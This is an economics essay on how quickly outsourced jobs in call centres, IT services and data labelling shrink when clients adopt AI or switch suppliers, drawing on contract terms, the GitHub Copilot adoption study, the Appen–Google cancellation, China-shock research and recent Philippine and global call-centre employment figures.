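A client can usually leave an outsourcing contract within months, so contract terms alone don't explain why outsourced jobs have often taken years to disappear. Most of the delay comes before the client gives notice, while it chooses and approves a replacement and reorganises the work around it. If the client has already done this, or if the replacement needs little preparation, the supplier can lose the jobs in weeks.

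### An outsourcing contract, step by step

Suppose the Ohio bank signs a contract for 400 agents in Manila. TaskUs, an American contractor, has about 65,500 staff, most of them in the Philippines. Its contracts typically run for one to three years and then renew automatically, according to its annual report to US regulators for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). If the bank's contract also renews automatically, the agents keep their jobs unless somebody at the bank acts before the deadline.

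The bank and the contractor also have to agree whether the bank pays by the hour or by the call. If it pays $12 an hour for an agent who resolves four calls an hour, each call costs $3. If an AI assistant then lets the agent resolve five, the bank needs 20% fewer hours and the contractor loses 20% of its revenue, so the contractor has little reason to introduce the assistant. If the bank instead pays $3 a call, the contractor can cut a fifth of the agents immediately and keep the savings until the bank renegotiates. Paying by the call can therefore lead to job cuts well before the contract is due for renewal, while paying by the hour tends to delay them.

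The bank then forecasts how many calls it will send. TaskUs' fees generally have minimums and maximums tied to such forecasts, which gives it some protection if the bank sends fewer calls than it forecast. Concentrix, which employs about 455,000 people in 74 countries, has less protection. Its *Form 10-K* for the year to November 2025 warns that clients may not guarantee any minimum volume, although the company has to hire in advance for the volume it expects. A bank that has promised no minimum can introduce a chatbot and send fewer calls to Manila without changing the contract.

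A three-year term also may not bind the bank for three years. Many of Concentrix's clients can leave for any reason with limited notice. Some of TaskUs' clients can do the same, with varying notice periods and sometimes a penalty, and others buy from month to month. These terms come from the companies' warnings to investors, which describe what clients can do but not how often they do it.

The last step, the handover, is often the main reason to stay. The new supplier has to recruit agents, train them on the bank's products and connect them to its systems, and for a while the bank may pay two suppliers for the same work. Suppose the handover costs as much as three months of the service. If the new supplier is 10% cheaper, the bank needs two and a half years to recover that cost, which is most of a three-year contract. If the replacement is 50% cheaper, it needs only six months. So a bank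 could sensibly ignore small savings for years and then accept a large one at once.

Big firms seem to rarely use their right to leave an outsourcing supplier. Concentrix's 30 largest clients have stayed with it for 16 years on average. A typical client probably leaves sooner, since these are the relationships that lasted, and even a client that stays may move its work between countries or buy less of it.

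### How buyers respond to a change in price

Economists have measured this slowness most carefully for trade in goods, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If imports fall by 2% when their price rises by 1%, the elasticity is −2. GAO's estimates of how jobs in Mexico's export plants respond to the US economy were also elasticities.

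*The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates how trade's response to tariffs grows over time, using product-level data from 1995 to 2018. When a country changes its standard tariff, the change affects exporters who pay that tariff but not those with special terms, such as members of a free-trade agreement. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the tariff's effect from other changes in demand. The elasticity of trade with respect to tariffs was about −0.76 in the year after a change and between −1.75 and −2.25 in the long run, which took seven to ten years to reach.

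If a tariff raised a supplier's price by 10%, its sales would fall by about 8% in the first year, only about two-fifths of the eventual fall of about 20%.

These estimates are a reasonable first guess at what would happen if Philippine call centres became 10% more expensive than Colombian ones, although they are based on goods, not services. They are a weaker guide to AI, which could change the cost of some tasks by far more than a typical tariff change does. In the handover example, a larger saving leads more clients to switch, and to switch sooner.

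### What renewals and attrition do to headcount

If clients do wait for renewal, contract length affects how fast an industry shrinks. Suppose every contract lasts three years, renewal dates are spread evenly, and each client cuts its outsourced staff by 30% at each renewal. Total headcount falls by 30% every three years, which is an annual decline of 1 − 0.7^(1/3), or 11.2%, and a half-life of about 5.8 years. With one-year contracts and the same cut at each renewal, the half-life is about 1.9 years.

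The higher a supplier's attrition, the more it can reduce headcount without layoffs. If 35% of staff leave each year and the supplier replaces half of them, headcount falls by 17.5% a year. TaskUs reports voluntary attrition of 26.6% in 2025 among staff employed for more than 180 days. If it replaced half of those who left, headcount would fall by 13.3% a year. The actual fall would probably be larger, because new recruits tend to leave more often and the 26.6% excludes dismissals.

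| Assumption | Annual rate of decline | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year contracts, 30% cut at each renewal | 11.2% | 5.8 years |
| The same, but the work grows 5% a year | 6.8% | 9.9 years |
| One-year contracts, 30% cut at each renewal | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 35% attrition, supplier replaces half | 17.5% | 3.6 years |
| 26.6% attrition, supplier replaces half | 13.3% | 4.9 years |

Attrition is one way of making the cuts that clients want, so adding the attrition rates to the renewal rates would be a mistake. A supplier with 35% attrition whose clients want 11.2% fewer staff each year only has to leave about a third of its vacancies unfilled. For a 30% cut, it has to leave six in seven unfilled, and for a cut of more than 35%, it has to lay people off. In practice, it may have to lay people off for smaller cuts too, because people stop leaving when other jobs become scarce, as they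 did in Mexico's border cities.

In the model, a client can also cut the same 30% at each renewal, whether the last one was a year ago or three. That makes sense if caution limits the cuts, for example because the bank refuses to put more than 30% of its calls at risk at once. It makes less sense if the technology is the limit, because after three years of progress a client could make three years' worth of cuts at once. Longer contracts would then delay the decline without slowing it. The average three-year contract is 18 months old and the average one-year contract is six months old, so an industry with three-year contracts would run about a year behind one with one-year contracts.

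If a single large improvement let every client halve its outsourced staff, three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates would stretch the loss over three years, at about 21% a year. Clients that can cancel on short notice could cut sooner. The 5.8-year half-life therefore results from habit and caution as much as from contract law, and firms may not wait for the renewal date.

### How 5,414 firms bought an AI coding assistant

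Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, provide the best evidence so far. They followed 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe that were already customers of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. The firms employed 38% of the US programming workforce. In January 2023 GitHub launched a business version of Copilot, an AI assistant that completes code and answers questions about it. (Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works at Microsoft.)

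Programmers in large firms usually can't install such a tool on their own, because legal, security and purchasing staff have to check the vendor, protect the firm's data and negotiate a price. These people already meet for scheduled reviews of the GitHub contract, and raising a new purchase there is much easier than organising a separate process. Firms tended to wait for the review even to change their order for a product they already used. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms buying extra GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review, and the share giving up licences rose from 4% to 14%.

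Even so, Copilot spread gradually. By mid-2025, two and a half years after the launch, 62% of the firms had bought it. Six months after reaching its review, a firm was 8.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting, and after a year it was 19.3 points more likely. Firms took longer to buy a new kind of product than to change their number of licences, even though they knew the seller and did not have to replace a supplier.

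The review dates also let Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's effect on jobs. GitHub had scheduled the reviews before the launch, so whether a firm's review fell in March or October was unlikely to depend on its hiring plans. Simply comparing adopters with other firms would be misleading, because adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022, before they had Copilot.

A year after the review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for theirs. Only about 19 in every 100 reviewed firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, however. If those firms account for the whole difference, their own hiring must have fallen by much more. In logarithms, the calculation is

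−0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41

which is a fall of about 34%. The same method with quarterly figures gives 29%, or a drop from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

The 29% estimate is much less certain than the 7.6% one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, which includes zero. It also applies only to firms that adopted because a review came up, and firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have responded differently.

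Other results support the view that Copilot reduced hiring. Job advertisements for technical staff fell by 14%, but firms took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them. Contract reviews before the launch had no effect on hiring, so the reviews probably didn't just coincide with annual budget cuts. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the later reviews, though it would have in a general hiring freeze.

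Departures didn't measurably increase. The estimated rise is 2.9%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. The total number of technical workers also showed no clear change in the first year, as we would expect, because the drop in hiring was small relative to the workforce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer means about 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce.

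The implied effect is larger for the firms that adopted because of the review. If such a firm hired 39 people a quarter instead of 55 for a full year, its technical workforce would end up about 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The effect took several months to appear, so the first-year loss would have been smaller, but the loss would continue as long as the firm kept hiring at the lower rate.

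Most of the reduction fell on people starting their careers. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at these firms, with no detectable fall in hiring of experienced engineers. Firms became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with about 1.3 more years since their first degree than before.

Copilot was only one reason that technical hiring was weak. Across the sample, technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and the decline began in March 2022, ten months before the launch. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of the fall to Copilot, depending on how many firms they assume responded like those in their main estimate.

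The result most relevant to host countries is also the least precise. Among 4,509 firms that already had staff in India, a review reduced technical hiring there by an estimated 6% or so, compared with 3% in the firms' home countries. But the margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so the study doesn't show whether AI favours offshore programmers or displaces them first. The study also doesn't track what the firms buy from contractors. A firm may protect its own staff more than a contractor's, because it can end the contractor's work without dismissing anyone itself.

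The results also describe an early tool. For most of the period, Copilot suggested code to a programmer who remained in charge. Newer systems can complete multi-step tasks by themselves, so they may replace more work per firm, but large firms still have to approve them.

### Redesigning the work takes longer than buying the tool

A firm that has bought the technology still has to change how people work, as AT&T had to change its numbering and billing before it could automate its exchanges. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe the effect on economic statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, needs a lot of complementary investment, including writing new procedures, retraining staff and reorganising data. Accountants and statisticians record most of this work as a cost, although it creates an asset the firm will use for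 years.

Suppose an insurance office has 100 workers who process 100,000 claims a year, or 1,000 each. It buys an AI system, and ten of the workers spend the first year rewriting the rules for incomplete forms and testing the system on old cases. The other 90 process 90,000 claims, so measured output across all 100 workers falls to 900 each. In the second year, 70 people can handle all 100,000 claims, and output per worker rises to about 1,430. On a graph, measured productivity traces a J, falling 10% and then rising 59%, although each worker processes only 43% more claims than before the office bought the system.

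Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms build up these hidden assets and too high once they start to benefit from them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that counting the assets connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. They studied productivity in the whole economy, not jobs in outsourcing, so their model doesn't estimate how many years a call centre would take to change.

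It does explain why jobs can survive after a firm buys a system that works. During the first year, the insurance office had a system that could replace 30 people but still needed all its staff. If it outsourced some claims to Manila, it might even have sent more there to clear the backlog. A contractor's business could therefore grow while the client was preparing to take the work away. As in manufacturing, a recession can shorten this stage.

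Some uses of AI need little redesign. A firm can give customer service agents a tool that drafts their replies without changing who does what, and the tool might save some time within weeks. Replacing the agents takes more work, because the firm has to decide what the system may promise a customer, when it should pass a case to a person, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

### Cutting back without cancelling

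Once the preparation is complete, the client can reduce the work it sends a supplier without ending the contract or waiting for it to expire. Meta provided 26% of TaskUs' revenue in 2025. TaskUs grew its revenue by 19% that year but forecast growth of only about 3.5% for 2026. MarketBeat reports that TaskUs' chief executive, Bryce Maddock, attributed the slowdown mainly to its largest client's plans to use AI to become more efficient, which would affect some of TaskUs' work.

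The forecast doesn't show how much work Meta intended to withdraw. If TaskUs' other clients increased their spending by 10%, overall growth of 3.5% would imply a cut of about 15% by Meta. If their spending grew more slowly, the implied cut would be smaller. Meta was still buying from TaskUs and discussing new projects with it, so a count of cancelled contracts would not have shown the change.

How much a supplier depends on one client also matters. Concentrix gets about 19% of its revenue from its five largest clients together, less than TaskUs gets from Meta alone. If one client cuts back, Concentrix has more opportunity to move the agents to another account. The smooth decline in the renewal model is realistic only for an industry with many clients who decide separately. A smaller supplier is more likely to shrink in steps.

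### Appen's 59 days

The Australian company Appen supplies technology companies with people who label data and judge the quality of search results. On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March, 59 days later. Appen said in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had no prior knowledge of the decision. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273.0 million revenue in 2023, or about 30%.

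Most of that money had gone to what Appen calls its crowd, a pool of more than a million freelance contractors around the world. Appen's gross margin on the Google work, meaning the share of revenue left after crowd expenses, was 26%, so about $61 million a year had paid for the crowd. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that the decision would hurt at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. The union was campaigning against the decision, and its estimate leaves out workers elsewhere.

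The cuts then reached Appen's own staff. Three weeks after Google's notice, Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) announced savings of $13.5 million a year, 80% of them by the end of March, and the eventual closure of the company's offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle.

The workers' income closely followed the contract in the first half of 2024. According to Appen (2024), revenue from Google was about $13 million, down from $37 million in the first half of 2023. At a 26% margin, the lost revenue would reduce crowd costs by nearly $18 million, and they fell by $17.5 million, or 21%. Spending on employees fell by a third, but much of this came from a separate and much larger round of cost cuts during 2023.

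Google could leave so quickly partly because it had little to hand over. Nearly all of its work with Appen belonged to a division that used the customers' own platforms and tools, so a new supplier only had to find people and train them to use Google's software. The workers were freelancers, whom Appen could stop using without the usual process of dismissing employees.

AI does not seem to have replaced these workers, at least not immediately. Google told The Guardian it would move the rating work to new suppliers as part of an effort to make its supplier arrangements more efficient, according to MediaPost's *Google Cancels Contract With Search Quality Rating And AI Data Company*. Some of Appen's contractors may have found the same work through those suppliers. As with the agents who lost their jobs in Jamaica, the occupation as a whole may have lost much less work than the one company did.

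Losing Google's business was also a single drop for Appen rather than the start of a trend. Excluding Google, its revenue in the first half of 2024 was only 1.5% lower than a year earlier, and projects related to generative AI had grown from 1.6% to 14.7% of that revenue.

The 59 days measure only the part of the change that Appen could see. Google had reviewed its suppliers beforehand, and a client that plans to use AI can likewise spend a year or two testing it without its contractor noticing. Later changes may need less preparation. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI companies often sell upgrades through existing contracts. If the Ohio bank has spent two years approving a chatbot and connecting it to its accounts, a better model from the same vendor may arrive as an update. The bank would still have to test the new version, but it could then send fewer calls to Manila the following month.

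## How long did displaced workers and places take to recover?

Google ended its contract with Appen in 59 days, but it may take much longer for workers who lose their jobs to earn as much again and for their communities to regain the work. The best-studied case is the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, often called the China shock. Most of the losses came within a decade, but in 2019, nearly two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization, the hardest-hit areas still had a smaller share of adults in work than they would have had without the shock.

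### How exposed was each place?

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form a local labour market. Some zones depended on industries such as toys and furniture, where Chinese imports grew quickly, and others on industries that China hardly affected. The 2013 paper measured exposure in dollars of Chinese imports per worker. The later papers use

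exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the US market)

If 20% of a town's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 15% of the US market, furniture adds 3 percentage points (0.20 × 15) to the town's exposure.

To leave out import growth caused by American demand, the three economists used Chinese exports to other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict each zone's exposure.

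They then compared a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed zone lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing jobs, its share of adults in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and its average weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8%. The population did not change significantly, so displaced workers had not simply moved to places with more jobs.

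Many displaced workers left the workforce. In areas exposed to trade, disability payments per person rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. That programme pays only temporarily, but most people who go on disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die.

*You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, objects that these papers mainly compare some places with others and don't measure the overall effect of trade with China. If an exposed town loses 3% of its jobs while other towns gain 1%, the method records a difference of four percentage points. It would record the same difference if the exposed town lost nothing and the others gained 4%. The 2013 paper's national estimate of 1.5 million manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007 therefore depends on the further assumption that exposed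 places lost jobs and did not just fall behind other places. For the same reason, "recovery" in this research means catching up with less exposed places.

### Still behind in 2019

The 2013 paper could not show how long the damage lasted, because Chinese imports were still growing when its data ended. China's share of American manufactured imports leveled off around 2010; it was 23.4% that year and 23.6% in 2018. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) used this plateau to see whether exposed places recovered once import competition stopped increasing.

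On average, places exposed to import competition had not recovered by 2019. Imports had reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.5% of the working-age population in a place with average exposure. Other industries had absorbed few of the workers, so 86% of that loss appeared as a fall in the overall employment rate. Income per person also grew more slowly in exposed places, and extra government payments made up little of the difference.

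The average combines places with many graduates and places with few, which fared very differently. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43% of North Hickory's working-age adults had a manufacturing job and 16% had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree.

In zones with relatively few graduates, like North Hickory, each extra percentage point of exposure lowered manufacturing employment by 1.7% of the working-age population by 2019 and total employment by 2.5%, so other local employers were cutting jobs too. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually rose, largely because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population there by about 9%, so the employment rate could recover without the lost jobs being replaced. Autor and colleagues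 also found signs that places dependent on a few industries did worse, though the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

Coal areas also recovered slowly, although trade with China did not cause their job losses. The number of American coal miners fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, a decline of 5.5% a year and a half-life of about 12 years. In 2006, coal areas still had lower employment rates than comparable places, and in 2019 their workers still earned less. Their populations did not become measurably smaller until after 2016.

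Jobs disappeared much faster in the Great Recession, but in 2019, ten years after it ended, the employment rate in a zone with average exposure was still about 1.7 percentage points lower than it would have been without the recession. Part of that gap may not be lasting damage, because the hardest-hit places had grown unusually fast before the recession and later attracted more residents.

### New jobs went to new people

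A place can regain its jobs without the original workers getting them. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested this by linking payroll, census and tax records to follow both individuals and places from 2000 to 2019. It reports the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure. A standard deviation is a common measure of how far a place is from the average.

| Effect of extra exposure, as % of the working-age population in 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
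|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |

By 2019, exposed places had lost about one in seven of their manufacturing workers but had added more jobs in other industries than they lost in manufacturing. Total employment took over a decade to recover, and most of the rapid growth came after 2014. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. All of the net growth was in industries that pay less than average for similar workers.

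But the share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower in 2019, because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. For example, if 700 of a town's 1,000 adults are employed, and the town then gains 21 jobs and 50 adults, employment rises by 3%, but the share of adults in work falls from 70% to 68.7%.

People who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants in their first American jobs filled most of the new positions. College graduates accounted for more than 95% of the net increase in employment, and women for nearly three-quarters of it. Employment among people without degrees did not catch up with that in less exposed places until 2019. Similarly, young women who came after the telephone operators found other work more easily than the operators did.

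The 2021 paper found little or no growth in other industries and fewer foreign-born residents in exposed places, while the 2025 study found strong growth in those industries and an inflow of immigrants. The studies use different records and adjust for different local characteristics, which may explain the disagreement. Both found a lower employment rate in 2019, so that result is more secure.

### What happened to the original workers

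Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the same extra exposure lowered the employment rate by nearly one percentage point by 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. But Autor and colleagues stopped counting people when they turned 65, so some of the apparent recovery may come from older workers who left the data without ever finding another job.

Those who found work often moved to a worse-paying industry. Before the losses, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid more than average for similar workers, compared with 39% of other workers. Exposure made manufacturing workers more likely to take a local job outside manufacturing and, surprisingly, less likely to take one in another area. It also made middle earners who stayed in local manufacturing less likely to move up into the top third of earners.

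The lowest-paid workers lost the most. Over 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in the most exposed industries lost 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings compared with similar workers in less exposed industries, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, an essay by the Economic Innovation Group, an American research group. For someone who started on $30,000 a year, that is a loss of $36,000, or about 7.5% of their starting salary each year. Middle-wage workers lost much less, and the highest-paid third lost almost nothing. Low-paid workers tended to stay with their employer until it made mass layoffs, while better-paid workers left earlier for other firms and industries.

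These figures average over everyone in an exposed industry, including people who never lost a job. The losses of those laid off were probably larger. In 1993, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found lasting earnings losses among Americans who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Davis and von Wachter later found that the losses were worse when the layoffs came in a recession, which is when employers tend to concentrate their cuts. Autor and colleagues cite studies from Finland, Germany and Britain in which workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports also had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries.

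### Is the China shock a guide to AI?

The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) treats the China shock as a warning. It argues that the United States failed to help displaced factory workers into equally good jobs and should start retraining people before AI takes office jobs. The Economic Innovation Group essay draws nearly the opposite lesson. Both expect AI to affect educated office workers most, so they disagree mainly about how well those workers would cope.

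The essay compares the 5% of American workers most exposed to Chinese imports with workers in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for many tasks. The second group is 27% of workers if "many" means at least half the tasks, and fewer than 1% if it means 90%. On either definition, the AI-exposed workers are better educated and better paid than the factory workers were, and the essay argues that such people find new work more easily.

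Jobs exposed to AI are also more evenly spread across the country. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. A local economy can usually cope with a few layoffs at a time, but it struggles when its main employers close at the same time and the remaining shops lose their customers.

The essay is right that concentration made the China shock worse, but moving helps workers less when job losses are spread evenly. A furniture worker in North Hickory could in principle have moved to a city that the shock had hardly affected. If AI reduces the demand for bookkeepers everywhere, a bookkeeper gains nothing by moving to another city to do the same job.

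The argument about education has a similar weakness. An accountant at a toy factory could take a job at a hospital, because Chinese toys didn't reduce the hospital's need for accountants. Accounting software can reduce that need at both. Degrees may still help people learn a new occupation, but the evidence from the China shock mostly shows whether they could take their existing skills to a different industry.

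The essay's claim that such people and places weathered the China shock "just fine" is also too strong. Autor and colleagues found that even the highest-paid third of manufacturing workers had lower employment rates during the first decade and had not quite caught up by 2019. Some of the more educated places recovered partly by losing residents.

The Economic Innovation Group concedes that AI could spread faster than Chinese imports did and affect far more people, but considers this unlikely, partly because data centres take time to build. It also argues that a central bank can respond better to a national slump than to the collapse of a few towns, because it sets one interest rate for the whole country.

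### Would Manila, Cebu or Bengaluru recover faster?

The essay covers only the United States, and its reassuring map does not apply to a country that exports office work. American bookkeepers are spread across thousands of employers in every region, but work for foreign clients is concentrated in the cities where contractors have their offices. A loss of office work spread evenly across America could therefore cause concentrated job losses in a city like Cebu, in the Philippines.

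Few outsourcing cities are likely to depend on one sector as heavily as North Hickory did, though. Outsourcing provides 3.8% of Philippine employment, and a city would need more than four times that share to match even Raleigh-Cary's dependence on manufacturing. Manila and Bengaluru are large cities with many other employers, so they probably resemble Raleigh-Cary more than North Hickory. A smaller city with a few big call centres would be at greater risk.

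Education may protect Bengaluru less than it protected Raleigh-Cary. Its programmers could move to Hyderabad or Pune, but contractors there sell similar services to the same foreign clients and would probably be cutting jobs at the same time. For a call-centre agent in Cebu, pay at other local employers matters more. If outsourcing pays much more than the alternatives, as American manufacturing did, an agent could find another job within weeks and still earn less for years. A survey that recorded only whether former agents were working would miss most of that loss.

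Limited unemployment insurance could make the first stage of recovery look faster. People without benefits or savings have to take whatever work they can find, so the employment rate may rebound while earnings do not. Limited insurance also does less to sustain spending at local shops. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers' pensions and public health insurance brought federal money into exposed American towns and helped pay for the new health-care jobs. An agent laid off in her twenties would not bring such income to Cebu for decades.

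A central bank in a host country would also be less able to control the slump. Lower interest rates in the Philippines would not make a bank in Ohio buy more call-center services. They might weaken the peso and make Philippine agents cheaper for foreign clients, but that would help the agents compete more with a rival like Colombia than with software that costs a fraction as much.

Brazil is in some ways a closer comparison for these cities than North Carolina, although its losses also came from import competition. After Brazil opened its economy to imports in the 1990s, the regions facing the most competition suffered lasting employment losses. Autor and colleagues, citing Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, say these losses were even larger than those in the United States. Other industries in Mexico seem to have absorbed displaced garment workers, while the lost jobs were harder to replace in Honduras.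 Whether other employers are hiring may therefore matter more than how rich the country is.

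## What has happened to call centres, IT services and online freelancing since 2022?

ChatGPT has been available for four years, long enough to see whether outsourced employment is following any of the older patterns. Call-centre employment worldwide has fallen by about 2% a year from its peak, although Philippine outsourcing is still growing. India's largest IT companies have cut staff and then hired again, with no clear trend. Online freelancers, who have no long contracts to protect them, lost about a fifth of some kinds of work within eight months.

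### Call centres shrank first in rich countries

Worldwide call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, released in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Across Revelio's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

Seventy quarters counted from March 2009 end in June 2026, two and a half years after the peak. The annual rate of decline is therefore

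1 − 0.947^(1/2.5) = 2.2%

and the half-life is about 32 years. That is a little faster than the number of American telephone operators fell in the 1930s. The decline is speeding up, because the latest year-on-year fall was the steepest of the eight. It cannot have been more than 5.3%, though, since headcount a year earlier was no higher than at the peak. Even if the entire loss had come in the last twelve months, the half-life at that rate would be nearly 13 years.

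The decline began in high-income countries. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count, according to official figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026), an American trade magazine. Many of these people work in shops and offices, not call centres. WDGC, the firm behind the article, suspects that the real fall is closer to 10%.

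A decline this slow requires hardly any layoffs. The same article puts staff turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45% a year, so an employer can shrink by 2% a year by leaving one in every 15 to 22 vacancies unfilled. Some companies have cut much faster. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 of its 9,000 customer service roles, or 44%, according to Rogelberg.

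Revelio also compared employment in call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, both grew at about the same pace. Afterwards, call centre employment stalled or declined while other office employment kept growing. This helps rule out a general slump in those countries as the cause, since a slump would have affected other offices too.

Few former agents get the office jobs that are growing. Of those who move to another job in these countries, 10.8% go into technical support, software and data, or "customer success", which means helping business clients get the most from a product. Their median pay rises by 7 to 13%. Half of the movers go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These percentages presumably leave out people who left and found no other job, so the average outcome is probably worse.

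### Why the Philippines is still adding jobs

Employment in Philippine contact centres, by contrast, has grown. Their trade association, CXAP, counted 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). CXAP's president said the growth contradicted the common notion that AI displaces workers.

But growth is slowing. Employment in the whole Philippine outsourcing industry, about nine-tenths of which is in CXAP's segment, rose by 8.2% in 2023, about 7% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, and is forecast to rise by 2.6% in 2026.

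Call-centre employment can fall worldwide and still rise in the Philippines if clients move some of the remaining work there as they automate. Suppose the Ohio bank has 600 agents at home and 400 in Manila. A chatbot starts handling a tenth of the calls, and the bank cuts 100 jobs, all in Ohio. It also moves 50 of the remaining Ohio jobs to Manila. The bank now has 900 agents instead of 1,000, but its Manila workforce has grown by 12.5%, from 400 to 450.

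There is good evidence that work is still arriving. Executives in CXAP's 2026 survey ranked bigger orders from existing clients as their main source of growth, followed by new clients. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that more than a dozen foreign contractors expanded in the Philippines within a year. Concentrix announced a 4,000-person site in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare planned to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

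Relocation is probably only part of the explanation. Revelio found that call centres in middle-income countries, which include the Philippines, had stalled or declined as a group. Losses in places like Jamaica could outweigh Philippine growth, but the two sources also count different things. CXAP's 1.68 million includes people who do accounting, human resources work and content moderation for clients, so that total could rise even if fewer people answered telephones.

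The sources also collect their figures differently. Revelio builds its estimates largely from public records such as online professional profiles. Agents without a profile are hard to count this way, and agents who leave their jobs may not update theirs for months. A trade association has an interest in reporting good news, and its members may still count people who have no work.

Philippine law makes the last problem worse by letting employers put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American contractor TTEC did this to at least 1,500 agents after Verizon ended a contract, and that about 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were also floating. Together they make up about 0.1% of the industry's workforce. Unions say that thousands of workers are floating, but even 20,000 would be only about 1% of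 the workforce, too few to turn the growth of 2025 into a decline.

### Fewer people per case, or more cases?

AI lets each agent handle more cases, so a client needs fewer agents for the same work. But it also lowers the cost of each case, so the client may decide to handle more of them, which would require more agents.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known measurement of the first effect and the source of the productivity gain that Punongbayan cited. The three economists studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during conversations, and agents chose whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

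As in manufacturing, whether a gain like this costs jobs depends on how much the work grows:

change in headcount = (1 + growth in cases) / (1 + growth in cases per agent) − 1

With a 15% productivity gain, headcount stays the same if the number of cases also grows by 15%. If cases grow by only 5%, headcount falls by about 9%, and if they grow by 25%, it rises by about 9%. If a chatbot resolves half of all cases without a person, the total number of cases has to double for headcount to stay the same.

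Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the second effect is stronger. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. According to Rogelberg, Slok argues that cheaper customer service leads companies to serve more customers, through more channels and in more markets. Slok's evidence is that Philippine employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025.

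This is plausible for some kinds of support. Many companies limit help by making callers wait or by closing at night, and would offer more of it if it cost less. It is less plausible for problems like lost bank cards, because customers don't lose more cards when calls cost the bank less. The Philippine figures can't settle the question, because most of that growth came before ChatGPT, and jobs that move from Ohio to Manila raise the Philippine total even if the number of cases stays the same. The worldwide total is a better test. It should be rising if cheaper service were creating more work for people than AI removed, but according to Revelio it has been falling for two years.

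Slok has also argued that AI can't be displacing many offshore workers, because unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India, as Fortune reported. But outsourcing employs such a small share of Filipino workers that unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point even if the industry lost a tenth of its jobs and nobody found other work. The recovery from the pandemic, which had pushed up unemployment in 2021, could easily hide a rise that small.

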